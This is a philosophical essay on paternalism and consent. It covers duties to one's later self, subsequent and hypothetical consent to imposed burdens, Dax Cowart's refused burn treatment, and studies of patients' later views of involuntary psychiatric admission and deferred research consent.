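A person might claim to own her successive selves, which would explain why Beth may donate. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* considers this claim as a reply open to Cholbi, whose account makes it especially wrong to interfere with someone's capacity to see certain ends as worth choosing. Its example is a recovered alcoholic who censors everything that might make drinking attractive to her child. The article argues that if the child would otherwise become an alcoholic whose life is in ruins fifty years later, the parent does no wrong, just as she would do no wrong by protecting somebody else. Cholbi could reply that the child owns all of his future selves. The article answers that every choice is made by the child at some particular time, and asks why the self at that time should own the others. This is a fair challenge to ownership,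 but it doesn't affect Brink's idea that the present self acts as deputy for the whole person, which doesn't depend on ownership.

### Duties to one's later self

In *Duty to Self*, the philosopher Paul Schofield tries to protect the later self without treating the person as two people. He starts from an old puzzle. If someone owes me something, I can usually let them off, so if I owed something to myself, I could let myself off whenever I liked, and the duty would not bind me. Schofield answers that only the person affected can waive a duty, and only from the perspective she occupies when she is affected. A smoker enjoys the cigarette now and suffers from it later, so she can't release herself now from the duty not to smoke. Muñoz, in *Review of Duty to Self, by Paul Schofield*, calls this answer one of the most interesting things ever said on the topic.

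Liberals normally think that the state may restrict people's freedom only to enforce duties and promote freedom. Schofield argues that if duties to oneself are real duties, the state may enforce some of them too. It may stop people from ruining their health by smoking, limit borrowing that would force someone to work later in life to pay for earlier pleasures, as in the case of Mara's loan, and refuse to recognise contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. These measures all stop people from doing something to themselves. To defend the draft in the same way, Schofield would need to show that people have a duty to bear considerable burdens to improve their later lives, and that this duty is strict enough for the state to enforce. Even for restrictions, it is hard to say where enforcement should end, and Muñoz asks about junk food, face tattoos and unflossed teeth.

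Muñoz thinks Schofield's rule about perspectives is too restrictive, because it seems to imply that a patient can't consent this morning to surgery this afternoon. Schofield could reply that the patient may still change her mind, and that her later will takes priority. But as Muñoz says, that would make her earlier consent valid until she withdraws it, whereas on Schofield's view it was never valid. The reply also doesn't cover after-effects such as a scar, which the patient can't call off once the operation is done. This is the strongest of Muñoz's objections, and it points to the same authority over one's own future that allows Beth to give away a kidney.

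Suicide is a problem for Schofield's view, as early death is for Wilkinson's. If a person with a good future kills herself, no later perspective exists from which she could object. Schofield could count the demands of perspectives that *would* have existed, but Muñoz argues that he would then seem committed to saying that we owe it to merely possible people to create them if their lives would be happy. Muñoz also reports an objection from the philosopher Yuliya Kanygina. If the smoker had never smoked, a happier later perspective would have existed in place of her painful one. The painful one would not have been improved, so it is hard to see how she could complain from it.

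Wilkinson faces a version of this problem with Jenny and answers that she can coherently regret her earlier choice because physical and psychological continuity link her to the woman who made it. Muñoz observes that when we regret a mistake, we regard the happier alternative as an upgrade for ourselves and don't mourn the perspective it would have replaced. These are good answers, but they work because the perspectives belong to one continuing person. A defender of later selves can't rely on that unity to explain those selves' complaints and then ignore it when the present self claims a right to decide for them.

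Schofield's rule also protects the earlier self, and more strictly than anything in Wilkinson does. The officials owed it to Mara not to force a miserable year on her, and that year affected her at twenty. If only Mara at twenty, from the perspective she had then, could release them, then Mara at thirty-five cannot waive the claim, just as the Russian husband cannot release his wife from her promise to the young socialist. Muñoz would say that this goes too far, since people can surely forgive a wrong done to them last year. McMahan gives a reason to be careful about what such forgiveness proves. He imagines a woman of sixty who would have had a better life if she had gone to a different university. She now has an interest in having gone where she did, because the better life would not have included the people she loves. Her attachment to them is rational, but going there was still against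 her interest at eighteen.

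## Can consent given later, or consent that would have been given, stand in for asking?

Suppose Mara, at thirty-five, tells the officials who drafted her that she has nothing against them. She may mean only that she forgives them. Some philosophers think she can also make the draft permissible by consenting to it afterward, much as she could have by agreeing beforehand. Others think the draft can be permissible because she *would* have agreed at twenty if asked.

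### A bet on later approval

The idea of subsequent consent goes back to Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972), where he proposed it as a limit on what parents may do. Dworkin thought that parents may, and sometimes must, restrict their children's freedom, because children find it hard to put off gratification and often misjudge what is good for them. But he called this a "wager" that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. On this view, before Ivo's parents set him six hours of practice a day, they should have considered whether he would agree with their decision as an adult.

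Dworkin did not extend the wager to adults. He noted that idealist philosophers had done something similar by arguing that many adults reason no better than children. On their view, whoever coerces these adults does only what they would do for themselves if fully rational, and so doesn't really oppose their will. Dworkin saw nothing to gain from ignoring the interference in this way.

Rosemary Carter made a bolder claim in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). She started from actual consent and built a condition that she considered both necessary and sufficient for justifying paternalism. Roughly, it covers people who consent beforehand, who consent afterwards, or who would consent afterwards if asked. If she is right, officials may draft Mara over her refusal as long as she later consents.

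In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tries to revive the idea of subsequent consent, which most philosophers had by then given up on. He matches every objection to it with an objection to consent given beforehand. Nobody abandons prior consent because of these problems, so he thinks nobody should abandon subsequent consent either. Peter Gardner had objected, for instance, that adults remember their schooldays too fondly. Chwang answers that people can also be too hopeful about the future, when they agree to something without thinking about its drawbacks. The objection therefore counts against badly informed consent, whether it is given before or after. Whether people are more often wrong about the past than about the future is a question for psychologists.

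### Being glad and not minding

Donald VanDeVeer, one of Carter's critics, imagined a gang of hoodlums knocking out a traveller before he can board a plane. The plane then explodes, killing everyone on it. The traveller is glad they hit him, but his gladness hardly shows that they were allowed to. Tziporah Kasachkoff, another critic, also took subsequent consent to be a kind of gratitude.

Chwang agrees about the hoodlums but denies that the traveller has consented to anything. Being grateful for something involves wanting it, he argues, but you can consent to something without wanting it. You can consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to go to your own, and you can want sunshine without consenting to it. On his account, consent depends on *not minding*. A person who doesn't mind what you did gives up her claim to compensation and her right to press charges. So the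 traveller can be glad of the blow and still sue. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be relieved and still make him pay for the bag. Someone can also consent afterwards to an act he had no wish for. When a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's article and only then asked for permission, Chwang had not wanted the draft cited, but he didn't mind and told the student so.

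Drafting Mara is therefore harder to justify than Carter's critics supposed. Officials who correctly predict that she will be better off, and even delighted with her career, have not predicted that she will consent, because she may enjoy all fifteen good years and still want an apology.

But if consent means giving up a claim, its timing matters. When a bank forgives a loan, it releases the borrower from a debt he really did owe. Consent given beforehand prevents the claim from arising, which is why the dentist owes her patient no amends. Mara can give up a claim at thirty-five only if she already had one. Her release explains why the officials need do nothing more for her, but not why they were entitled to draft her. Chwang tentatively suggests that subsequent consent may be a form of forgiveness, and people usually forgive one another for wrongs, so even his student would have done better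 to ask first.

### Consent that comes too late, or never

VanDeVeer found it "surpassingly mysterious" that later consent could remove a right someone had earlier, and wondered whether it required causes that work backwards in time. Chwang replies that a bank grants a loan today because of future repayments, and nobody finds this mysterious. The comparison removes the puzzle about time, but the bank has agreed to the loan and is risking its own money, whereas the officials are risking a year of Mara's life.

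VanDeVeer also pointed out that the person may die before consenting. If lightning kills Mara at twenty-two, she will never consent, and it seems odd that her chance death should determine whether officials acted rightly two years earlier. In reply, Chwang distinguishes judging an act by the facts from judging it by what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but someone maliciously convinces the surgeon that she agreed. Judged by the facts, the surgeon operates without consent, so bad luck can undermine prior consent too. Judged by reasonable expectations, the surgeon does nothing wrong, but neither do officials who had good reason to expect Mara's approval. VanDeVeer's objection works only if we judge the surgeon by reasonable expectations and the officials by the facts.

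That is a fair answer to the lightning case, but it commits Chwang to holding officials to the surgeon's standard of evidence, which few drafts would meet. The risky draft fails one time in five. If only the people who gain later say they don't mind, officials who draft a thousand people can expect about two hundred never to consent. A surgeon who learned that one in five of her consent forms was forged would stop operating until she had spoken to the patients. She could check because each patient had already said yes or no, but officials can't check an answer that is fifteen years away.

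Chwang grants that expectations of later consent may often be too weak. He takes his example of a strong one from John Stuart Mill. An officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and, with no time to warn him, seizes him and turns him back. The officer can be nearly certain that the man won't mind. But the man only wanted to cross the river and never refused to be kept off an unsafe bridge, so the officer doesn't have to weigh expected later consent against a present refusal.

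Even someone who lives long enough to give an opinion may change it. Kasachkoff asked what we should say if a person comes to approve of what others did to her and later regrets it again, and how many times we should let her change her mind. Chwang answers that people also waver before an act, and that we can't simply take their last word then either, because they may have said no while sober and then yes while drunk. He mentions Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary decision should count, but doubts that any simple rule will work.

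Whether Mara consents afterwards could depend entirely on when she is asked. If we go by her last answer before the act, the matching rule for afterwards is to go by her first. She would give that answer at twenty-one, when she has had all of the burden and none of the benefit. By thirty-five she has had the whole benefit, and at fifty she may think mainly about what she missed. Her being well informed at thirty-five is no reason to prefer that answer, because she is no less informed at fifty. If officials may choose the date, they can usually find one when she would give the answer they want.

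### Approval that the burden produces

A mad scientist could brainwash people into not minding what he had done to them. Chwang treats this as another change of mind, in which their opinion before the brainwashing counts for more. He admits that this won't work for children, who may never have had an earlier opinion. Members of a cult, for example, might restrict their children harshly and also instil beliefs that lead the children to approve of the restrictions later. Haley Richmond observed that ordinary parents do something similar, since a successful upbringing includes both the rules and the values by which a grown child judges them. Chwang concludes that some ways of producing approval are legitimate and others are not. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's rational faculties, and it would also invalidate consent given beforehand. He leaves open which other ways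 are acceptable.

The comparison with prior consent overlooks that a burden can always influence what the person later thinks of it. A year of training, for example, may produce its own approval without anybody intending it. An operation can't influence the consent given before it, so anyone who wants to corrupt that consent has to do something else, such as lie or threaten.

Asking whether the approval was formed by bypassing reason is also not enough, because children raised in a cult may reason well from premises that nobody let them question. A better question is whether the person still approves once she knows how she came to approve and has lived among people who disagree. Reading lessons should pass this test easily, since a literate adult can read arguments against schooling. Ivo's case is more doubtful. At forty he may say that music was worth every lost afternoon, and he may be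 right about the value of music, but the practice left him almost no chance to discover what else he might have loved.

Approval can therefore be easiest to predict when it is worth least. If Mara's training mostly taught obedience, officials could expect nearly all its graduates to endorse it. Any kind of agreement can raise this suspicion. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) starts from the thought that consent is extremely important and often suspicious, then discusses adaptive preferences, which people form to fit the options they have.

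### When the person said no at the time

The most disturbing objection concerns a man Chwang calls Don Juan. He has sex with women who refuse him, because he has good reason to believe they will change their attitude afterwards. This is rape even if the women later say they approve.

One of Chwang's two replies is that the Don Juan example misleads us, because we imagine women who come to welcome what happened, and welcoming is not consenting. If a woman neither welcomed it nor minded it, he says, then what Don Juan did was arguably permissible. Most people will see this as a reason to reject the view.

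His other reply accepts that Don Juan did wrong and attributes this to special rules about sex. If a woman agreed yesterday and refuses now, a man who goes ahead rapes her. We infer that a refusal at the time outweighs agreement at another time, at least when something so intimate is at stake, not that consent given beforehand never counts. Someone who agrees to sell his Beatles records for $50 and changes his mind the next day has a weaker claim to back out.

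This shows that Don Juan's guilt can't prove on its own that subsequent consent is always worthless. But it doesn't help justify drafting Mara after she refuses. Compulsory training controls where she sleeps, what she does with her body and whom she sees for a year, so it is closer to the sexual case than to the sale of some records. The record seller had also bound himself in advance. People sometimes do this to guard against their own later refusals. In an example Gerald Dworkin uses, Odysseus had his men tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him once he heard the Sirens. They may disregard his protests because he instructed them to. Mara's approval at thirty-five can't serve as that kind of instruction, because it comes after the officials have already overridden her refusal at twenty.

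Chwang's method of matching objections fails here for a more general reason. When someone asks you beforehand, your yes matters partly because your no would have stopped them. By the time Mara says at thirty-five whether she minds, she has already spent the year in training. Her answer can settle whether the officials still owe her an apology, but it can't give her the control over that year that she would have had if they had asked.

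### Consent that nobody gave

If officials can't ask Mara because she is unconscious, they may say that she would have agreed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized a similar argument in Rawls, saying that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a pale form of an actual one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates the worry with a thirsty person, who isn't helped by the fact that there would have been water in other circumstances.

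Judith Jarvis Thomson and other philosophers also doubt that hypothetical consent adds anything to the justification for an act. Enoch presents this doubt as an argument about an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion.

1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
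3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second holds because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of those reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work.

Enoch is willing to grant the argument up to step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any soluble substance would have a certain biological effect, solubility may explain that effect better than the particular structure underneath. Similarly, the patient might have consented because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, and only because she would have said yes, then her hypothetical consent does matter. Enoch adds that the argument may still succeed when the imagined condition is "if she had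 been rational", because then we are asking what reasons there are to consent, not what she would have said.

But Enoch's own examples show that "she would have said yes" is not quite the right test. Two more unconscious patients need blood, and both would have refused it, one because he is terrified of needles and the other because she is a Christian Scientist whose religion, in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions. Enoch thinks that the doctor may treat the man, and that treating the woman is at least more problematic, though he isn't sure that it would be wrong. The man probably regards his fear as something to overcome, while the woman's faith is part of who she is. Treating her against it is, in Enoch's words, "a kind of an assault on the self".

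Later gladness can't explain the difference between the two patients. The man may well be happy about the transfusion when he wakes up, but the woman could be happy too, if her religion forbids accepting a transfusion but doesn't regard it as bad to have had one. Enoch thinks her commitment to refusing still mattered when the doctor was deciding. If so, a doctor who could perfectly predict how both patients would feel afterward would still not know everything relevant to how to treat them.

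Enoch describes a Christian Scientist who would have given in at the last moment and asked for a blood transfusion. His commitments count against the transfusion, and his hypothetical answer counts in favour. Enoch thinks the case falls somewhere between those of the steadfast believer and the ordinary patient. This suggests that hypothetical consent matters in addition to a person's deep commitments, and isn't only a way of describing them.

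Enoch gives hypothetical consent a limited role. People care about consent partly because they want their lives to reflect their deep commitments. Enoch calls this non-alienation. They also care about sovereignty, which means having the last word on matters that are theirs to decide. He imagines his daughter keeping the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health, though he understands the risk and insists on having it. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is his, and it would be beside the point to tell him that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Hypothetical consent can address worries about alienation, but it does not count as consent where sovereignty is at stake.

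### Evidence about her, or about people in general

Officials might claim that Mara would have agreed because she told her sister last month that she was longing to enrol. They might know only that nine in ten people her age say yes. Or they may mean that a rational person ought to agree, since the training is good for her. This last claim is no evidence about Mara. It follows from the sum of +20, so a defender of the balancing account who adds that "any rational person would consent" gives no further reason to accept the account.

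Like the agreement-based argument for compulsory seat belts, Gerald Dworkin's case for paternalism towards adults relies on what rational people would accept. He treats such restrictions as a kind of insurance policy, especially against dangerous and irreversible choices. He warns, however, that a dispute about what rational people would agree to may really be a dispute about values. He would also require the authorities to meet a heavy burden of proof and to use the least restrictive means available, even at great expense.

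Statistics about other people are better evidence, but officials should rely on them only until they have stronger evidence about the person herself. If Mara's sister tells them that Mara has spent two years saving to sail round the world at twenty, the figure of nine in ten hardly matters. Similarly, most patients who need a transfusion want one, but a doctor who finds a card in a patient's purse explaining her religious objection can no longer presume that she does.

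Singh separates these tests in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, calling consent based on a person's own aims subjective and consent based on what everyone ought to want objective. Singh thinks that if Wealthy had known the islanders well enough to be almost sure that each would accept the risk of a falling cube, we might still condemn him but judge his liability differently. For objective consent, Singh imagines a tour group asleep on a train during a glorious sunset over a rainforest. The guide has no time to wake everyone, so he presses a button that sends a mild electric current through the seats. Perhaps only an unreasonable passenger would object. But Singh argues that such appeals look plausible only when the harm is trivial. If the current broke people's wrists, nobody would think it enough to say that the passengers would have consented in order to see the view.

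Shiffrin's distinction between preventing harms and adding benefits also shapes her view of hypothetical consent. When we know little about someone's will, she thinks we may presume that he would consent to a burden that prevents harm, but should presume that he would not consent to one that adds benefits. She finds Unlucky's hypothetical consent doubtful, partly because it isn't clear whether that consent must be certain, likely or rationally required. She lists four factors that weaken an appeal to hypothetical consent.

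| Factor | The drowning swimmer | Mara, unconscious on the last day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No great harm will follow if nobody acts | Absent, since she will die | Present, since her life stays at 16 a year |
| The harm from acting may be severe | Present to a degree, since her arm breaks | Present, since she falls to 6 for a year |
| The person can't escape the imposed condition without high cost | Present until the arm heals | Present, since nobody can leave the list |
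| The guess isn't based on features of this person | Present, but almost everyone wants to live | Depends on what the officials know about her |

We can't simply count the factors, because the rescuer's act would then be hard to justify too. He may break the swimmer's arm while knowing very little about her because so much depends on it. Mara's officials don't have that justification, and they could remove the third factor by letting her leave and weaken the fourth by ringing her sister.

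### The four versions of the draft

If Mara agreed to the training, neither later consent nor hypothetical consent seems to be needed. But Chwang holds that a conscientious agent must consider whether a person will mind afterwards as well as whether she minded before. Suppose Mara agreed to the risky draft, the gain never came, and at thirty-five she minds a great deal. On Chwang's view, her later attitude should count to some extent against officials who did exactly what she asked. Most of us would say that it shouldn't count against them at all, provided they were honest with her about the odds. Anyone who gives weight to later approval has to explain why later disapproval doesn't have similar weight.

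Hypothetical consent is most useful when nobody could ask Mara. She has made no decision for the officials to override, so they can try to act on what she cares about. If they have good evidence about Mara herself, and she can leave when she wakes up, enrolling her seems defensible even if the training only improves her career. If they have only a statistic and she cannot leave, Shiffrin's presumption against them still holds. The officials should also ask her afterwards whether she minds, and make amends if she does.

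Evidence that Mara would have said yes does much less to justify the officials' actions when they could have asked her and did not. Enoch reports the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. His reactions are consistent because he cares about being the one who decides, as well as about the book. The officials' confidence that Mara would agree gave them no reason to skip asking her.

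In the version where Mara refused, the officials can say only that she would have agreed if something about her had been different. A misunderstanding might have helped their case, but she understood the offer, so they can only mean that she would have agreed if she had weighed the year as they do. Gerald Dworkin discusses a man who knows the risks of driving without a seat belt and says the nuisance of fastening it outweighs them. Dworkin considers this irrational and predicts that after a serious accident the man would admit the nuisance hadn't been so bad. He finds it easier to justify interfering with people like himself, who weigh the risk as everyone else does but neglect the belt anyway, because that doesn't impose a value they reject. If Mara had wanted the training but kept putting off the paperwork, officials who enrolled her would have been helping her do what she had decided.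 But she considered the year and decided against it, so any yes they attribute to her comes from their own judgment of what the year was worth.

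## What do people later say about burdens imposed for their own good?

Some people who were given treatment they had refused, or were never asked about, have later said what they think of it. The best known is Dax Cowart.

### Dax Cowart

In the summer of 1973, when Cowart was twenty-five, a propane explosion in Texas killed his father and burned more than two-thirds of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and the use of his hands, and for more than a year he endured extremely painful treatment while demanding that his doctors stop and let him die. After almost a year the hospital brought in a psychiatrist. Cowart says the aim was to have him declared incompetent, but that psychiatrist and a second one both found him competent, and the doctors continued treating him anyway.

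Cowart later became a lawyer and lived until 2019. *Confronting Death* (1998) is the published version of a public conversation he held in 1996 with Robert Burt, a Yale law professor. Burt thought doctors should argue with a patient like Cowart before accepting a refusal of treatment.

Dax Cowart called himself happier than most people and admitted that he had been wrong in hospital to think he could never want to live blind and disfigured. But when someone in an audience asked whether he was glad that the doctors had fought his request to die, he said no, because the pain had been "pure hell". He was grateful only that they had honestly believed they were acting in his interest. This is harsher than the way people often retell his story, in which he was glad to be alive but thought his refusal should have counted. He said that several times a year he asked himself whether, knowing what he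 now knew, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die if the same thing happened again, and the answer was always yes. According to CU Anschutz's *Dax Cowart died*, he found his later life meaningful but maintained to the end that he should have been allowed to stop treatment.

A person can think his life is good, that he would rather not have been put through what made it possible, and that nobody had the right to do it. A survey with one question about whether it was worth it would miss most of these views.

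Cowart's case is awkward for the balancing account. He said it took seven years before life was really worth living, and he tried to kill himself twice in that time. Nearly forty better years followed. If we only count years, the benefits of treatment seem to far outweigh the burdens, and Cowart knew better than anyone what those years were like. He may have given extreme pain far more weight than a count of years does. He also rejected the form of the argument, saying that "all's well that ends well" ignores what he had to go through.

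Cowart added that the mind blocks out much of such pain, so even he could no longer fully appreciate what a burn patient suffers. If he was right, people who later approve of a painful burden may be approving of a milder one than they bore. It is more striking, then, that Cowart did not approve, since his memory had faded too.

At the same hospital, the director of the burn ward wanted to operate on Cowart's fingers, and Cowart refused because earlier surgery on his hands had hurt so much. A medical student who visited every day asked him why, and whether he would agree if someone could keep him out of pain. The director promised as much medication as was safe, Cowart consented, and the director kept his word. Cowart thought he might possibly have accepted the rest of the treatment too if his pain had been controlled and he had had much better professional support. He didn't object to doctors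 confronting a patient who refuses treatment, but he said that for someone in as much pain as he was, this should last no longer than a day.

### The thank-you theory

Cowart was competent when he refused. Psychiatrists more often defend compulsory treatment for people whose illness has damaged their judgment. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the thank-you theory for people with a serious, reliably diagnosed illness who refuse treatment when they are not competent to decide. The test was whether a reasonable person with that illness and suffering would give up that much freedom in that hospital for the results the treatment usually achieves.

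Stone's test is about what a reasonable person would accept beforehand, so despite what the name suggests, a patient could meet it and never thank anybody. *Coercion in psychiatric care*, a review, describes a widespread belief among psychiatric staff that patients' later gratitude makes up for coercion. The test and later gratitude are still connected, because if the illness is what makes patients refuse, and the treatment is worth having, most of them should say it was worthwhile once they have recovered. Researchers can check whether they do.

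Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010) described their study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, as the largest prospective study of the subject. They interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in eleven European countries within a week of admission, then again one month and three months after admission. They asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and any answer above 5 counted as approval. Stefan Priebe also led a study of 22 hospitals in England that used the same scale and followed up after a year.

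| | Interviewed in the first week | Interviewed again | Approved, of those interviewed again | Possible range for everyone first interviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven countries, one month | 2,326 | 1,809 (22% lost) | 55% | 43–65% |
| Eleven countries, three months | 2,326 | 1,613 (31% lost) | 63% | 44–74% |
| England, one year | 778 | 396 (49% lost) | 40% | 20–69% |

The last column shows what the figure would be if all the patients lost to follow-up had disapproved, and if all had approved. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end. These ranges leave out the half of eligible patients whom the researchers never interviewed and, in the European study, anyone too ill to consent to an interview. Of all 1,570 eligible patients in the English study, we know that about 10 per cent approved after a year and about 15 per cent did not, but we don't know what the other three-quarters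 thought.

Some patients surely came to approve as they recovered, but missing answers could explain most of the rise from 55 to 63 per cent. There were 196 fewer answers at three months, and if all the missing ones had come from people who disapproved, the share would have risen to 62 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Priebe and colleagues found that the patients who stayed in the study resembled the original group in age, sex, diagnosis and symptoms. That is some reassurance, but they did not compare resentment of the hospital, which is the most likely reason for not wanting to talk to a hospital researcher.

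Approval doesn't rise steadily with time either. In twenty of the English hospitals, 45 per cent approved at one month and 50 per cent at three. After a year, 40 per cent approved across all 22 hospitals. These were not exactly the same people, so the fall may again be partly due to who answered. If the fall is real, officials who can choose when to ask Mara could pick a time when she is more likely to approve, such as three months.

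### What predicts approval, and what patients approve of

The thank-you theory fits the evidence fairly well on one point. In England, patients who were functioning worst when they were admitted were more likely to say a year later that the admission had been justified, as one would expect if serious illness had kept them from seeing that they needed help. The theory fits less well on other points. The severity of symptoms at admission did not predict later approval in either study, but patients' opinion of their treatment in the first week did. In the English study, each extra point on a ten-point satisfaction scale multiplied the odds of approval a year later by 1.27, although under the theory patients' opinions should count least in that first week.

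Approval also varied by country, from 46 per cent to 86 per cent at three months, and differences in age, diagnosis and symptoms did not explain the gap. Patients in Slovakia had some of the most favourable views and patients in England the least. Priebe and colleagues found a roughly similar order when they ranked the countries by how well their laws protect patients' interests, though they call any explanation based on these laws speculative. Hospital practice may matter as well. According to *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016), 57.7 per cent of forcibly medicated patients in ten European countries approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others. Seclusion and physical restraint made no significant difference. About one in nine of these patients was still in hospital when interviewed,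 so their views were hardly retrospective.

Some patterns are inconsistent. Living alone was associated with less approval across Europe but more approval in England, and the researchers gave a plausible explanation for each result.

All these figures come from asking whether the admission was right, but patients make finer distinctions when they get the chance. When Katsakou and colleagues interviewed patients about their reasons, some were ambivalent. They believed that they had needed acute treatment and that the hospital had averted further harm, but thought that care in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough. Such a patient could honestly circle a 7 and still reject the compulsion. In a South African study, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they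 had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. The review of coercion in psychiatric care cites a study in which 51 per cent of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person, as did 38 per cent of voluntary patients.

Some people are also grateful later. *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia* (2020), a systematic review of interview studies, includes patients who credit compulsory treatment with preventing their suicide, and one who said that it "showed somebody cared". *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (2026) reports that young people treated for anorexia often express thanks after they recover, particularly when they have solid relationships with their carers and the treating team. It also notes that such gratitude does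 not usually justify paternalism in medicine, though some people treat anorexia as an exception.

These figures give limited help to a doctor deciding whether to commit someone. At three months, 27 per cent of the European patients answered below 5, and another 11 per cent gave exactly 5. A doctor who commits patients because she expects them to agree later would be wrong about more than one in four, and she couldn't tell which ones from their symptoms. That is worse than the one in five for Mara's risky draft. She may still have good grounds for committing them, such as the danger they are in, but then those grounds have to justify the decision.

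### Asking after the emergency

The version of the draft in which nobody could ask Mara resembles a problem that emergency researchers regularly face. Someone whose heart has stopped can't agree to join a trial, and the treatment can't wait. Many ethics committees therefore allow deferred consent, in which researchers enrol the patient at once and ask the patient or a relative for agreement as soon as possible afterwards.

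Few people refuse consent when asked afterwards. *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* (2026) covers 291 eligible patients, many of them brought in after a cardiac arrest, an assault or a car crash, whom researchers scanned straight away for studies of prognosis, before seeking consent. Within seven days they had consent for 252 patients, while five families refused, so 98 per cent of those who gave an answer agreed. The researchers could not reach anyone for the other 34, and an ethics board waived the consent requirement. About a third of the patients died in hospital, and the researchers were more likely to obtain consent when the patient survived. Because only five families refused, this difference must mostly reflect whom the researchers could reach.

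Most of the people who consented were relatives. A husband's agreement on day five may be good evidence of what his wife would have wanted, but it isn't her later approval, and she may never have given a view.

*Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (2026) followed up a trial that randomly assigned people in cardiac arrest to ordinary resuscitation or to a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Of about thirty patients and relatives who replied, 81 per cent were positive about enrolling patients without prior consent, and three people objected. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, bereaved families were no more critical than survivors. If that holds up in larger samples, it would mean that approval doesn't simply follow a good outcome. But about a fifth of those who replied did not remember being told about the trial, so some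 of them were approving of something they had only just learned about.

Support for deferred consent looks weaker when people judge a hypothetical case. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* (2015), a rapid review, reports a low-risk Australian study in which 95.6 per cent of participants enrolled by deferred consent said they would have agreed beforehand. When patients in another study considered a hypothetical low-risk trial, 48 per cent found deferred consent highly acceptable and 37 per cent were neutral. About three-quarters preferred that a relative be asked first if one was available to decide. *Attitudes to drug trials among relatives of unconscious intensive care patients* (Perner, Ibsen and Bonde, 2010) found that 27 of 42 relatives would accept deferred consent if treatment had to start quickly.

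People may overestimate how much they would mind. They may also find it easier to accept what has already happened, especially when refusing can't undo it. These surveys can't separate the two explanations, and they also miss the views of people who don't reply. Gamble, Nadel and colleagues (2012), in *What Parents of Children Who Have Received Emergency Care Think*, wrote to 220 families whose children had had meningitis or a related infection, and 68 replied. Bereaved families replied about as often as the rest, but the views of about two-thirds of each group are unknown.

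We can learn only a little about Mara from deferred consent. Much of the evidence concerns light burdens that hardly anyone minds, such as a scan lasting a few minutes. The research is also partly meant to benefit future patients, so a relative who agrees may be making a gift on the patient's behalf rather than judging that the enrolment was good for her. The evidence does support the modest conclusion that most people will accept enrolling an unconscious person and asking her afterwards, as long as the burden is small and someone does ask.

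### Being glad of what one would have been better without

Even if researchers could reach every patient, and all of them approved of both the compulsion and its result, it could be a mistake to conclude that the people who imposed the burden had been right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why this can be so even when nobody is confused or brainwashed.

She begins with a harmless example. Choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema, she realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has the baby, she will love it and be glad she had it. If she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. The same reasoning therefore implies both that she should have a baby now and that she should not.

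Harman thinks the young mother's gladness is entirely reasonable, not just sentiment. The mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still prefer things as they are, because she loves this child. At fourteen she had no child to love, so she did not yet have this reason. What it is reasonable to prefer changes as our attachments change. Harman therefore rejects the principle that if you know you will reasonably prefer something later, when you will be no worse at judging, you ought to prefer it now.

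Harman's example of deafness is closer to an imposed burden, because the parents decide and the child lives with the result. Parents who turn down a cochlear implant for their deaf baby can expect him to become a happy adult whose deafness has shaped his friendships and character, and who doesn't wish he had become somebody else. Some critics would call his contentment an adaptive preference. Harman doesn't think it is misguided, but she denies that it shows the parents chose well. She also thinks hearing would have been better for the child, though she admits this is controversial. A reader who disagrees with her about deafness can still accept the argument, since the grown child would probably be glad of his life whichever choice was better.

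Harman gives an example close to Mara's case. Someone considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime knows that it would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would come to value these traits, though she now likes challenging authority. Harman argues that this is not a good reason to join. If the prospect of coming to value these traits doesn't give the recruit a good reason to join, it can hardly give officials a reason to make Mara join. By thirty-five, Mara may be married to someone she met in training, and she will be glad she served that year. But she would very likely also have been glad if she had spent the year at sea instead.

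Being glad of a past choice is still some evidence that it was the better one, because that is usually why we are glad. Harman lists things that undermine this evidence, including misleading information, love for a particular person, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. This suggests a way of reading the psychiatric studies. If a patient approves of her admission because the treatment stopped voices that terrified her, her approval is good evidence that the doctors were right to admit her. If another approves because she met her husband on the ward, her approval is hardly evidence at all. Both patients could score 10 on Priebe's scale despite their different reasons.

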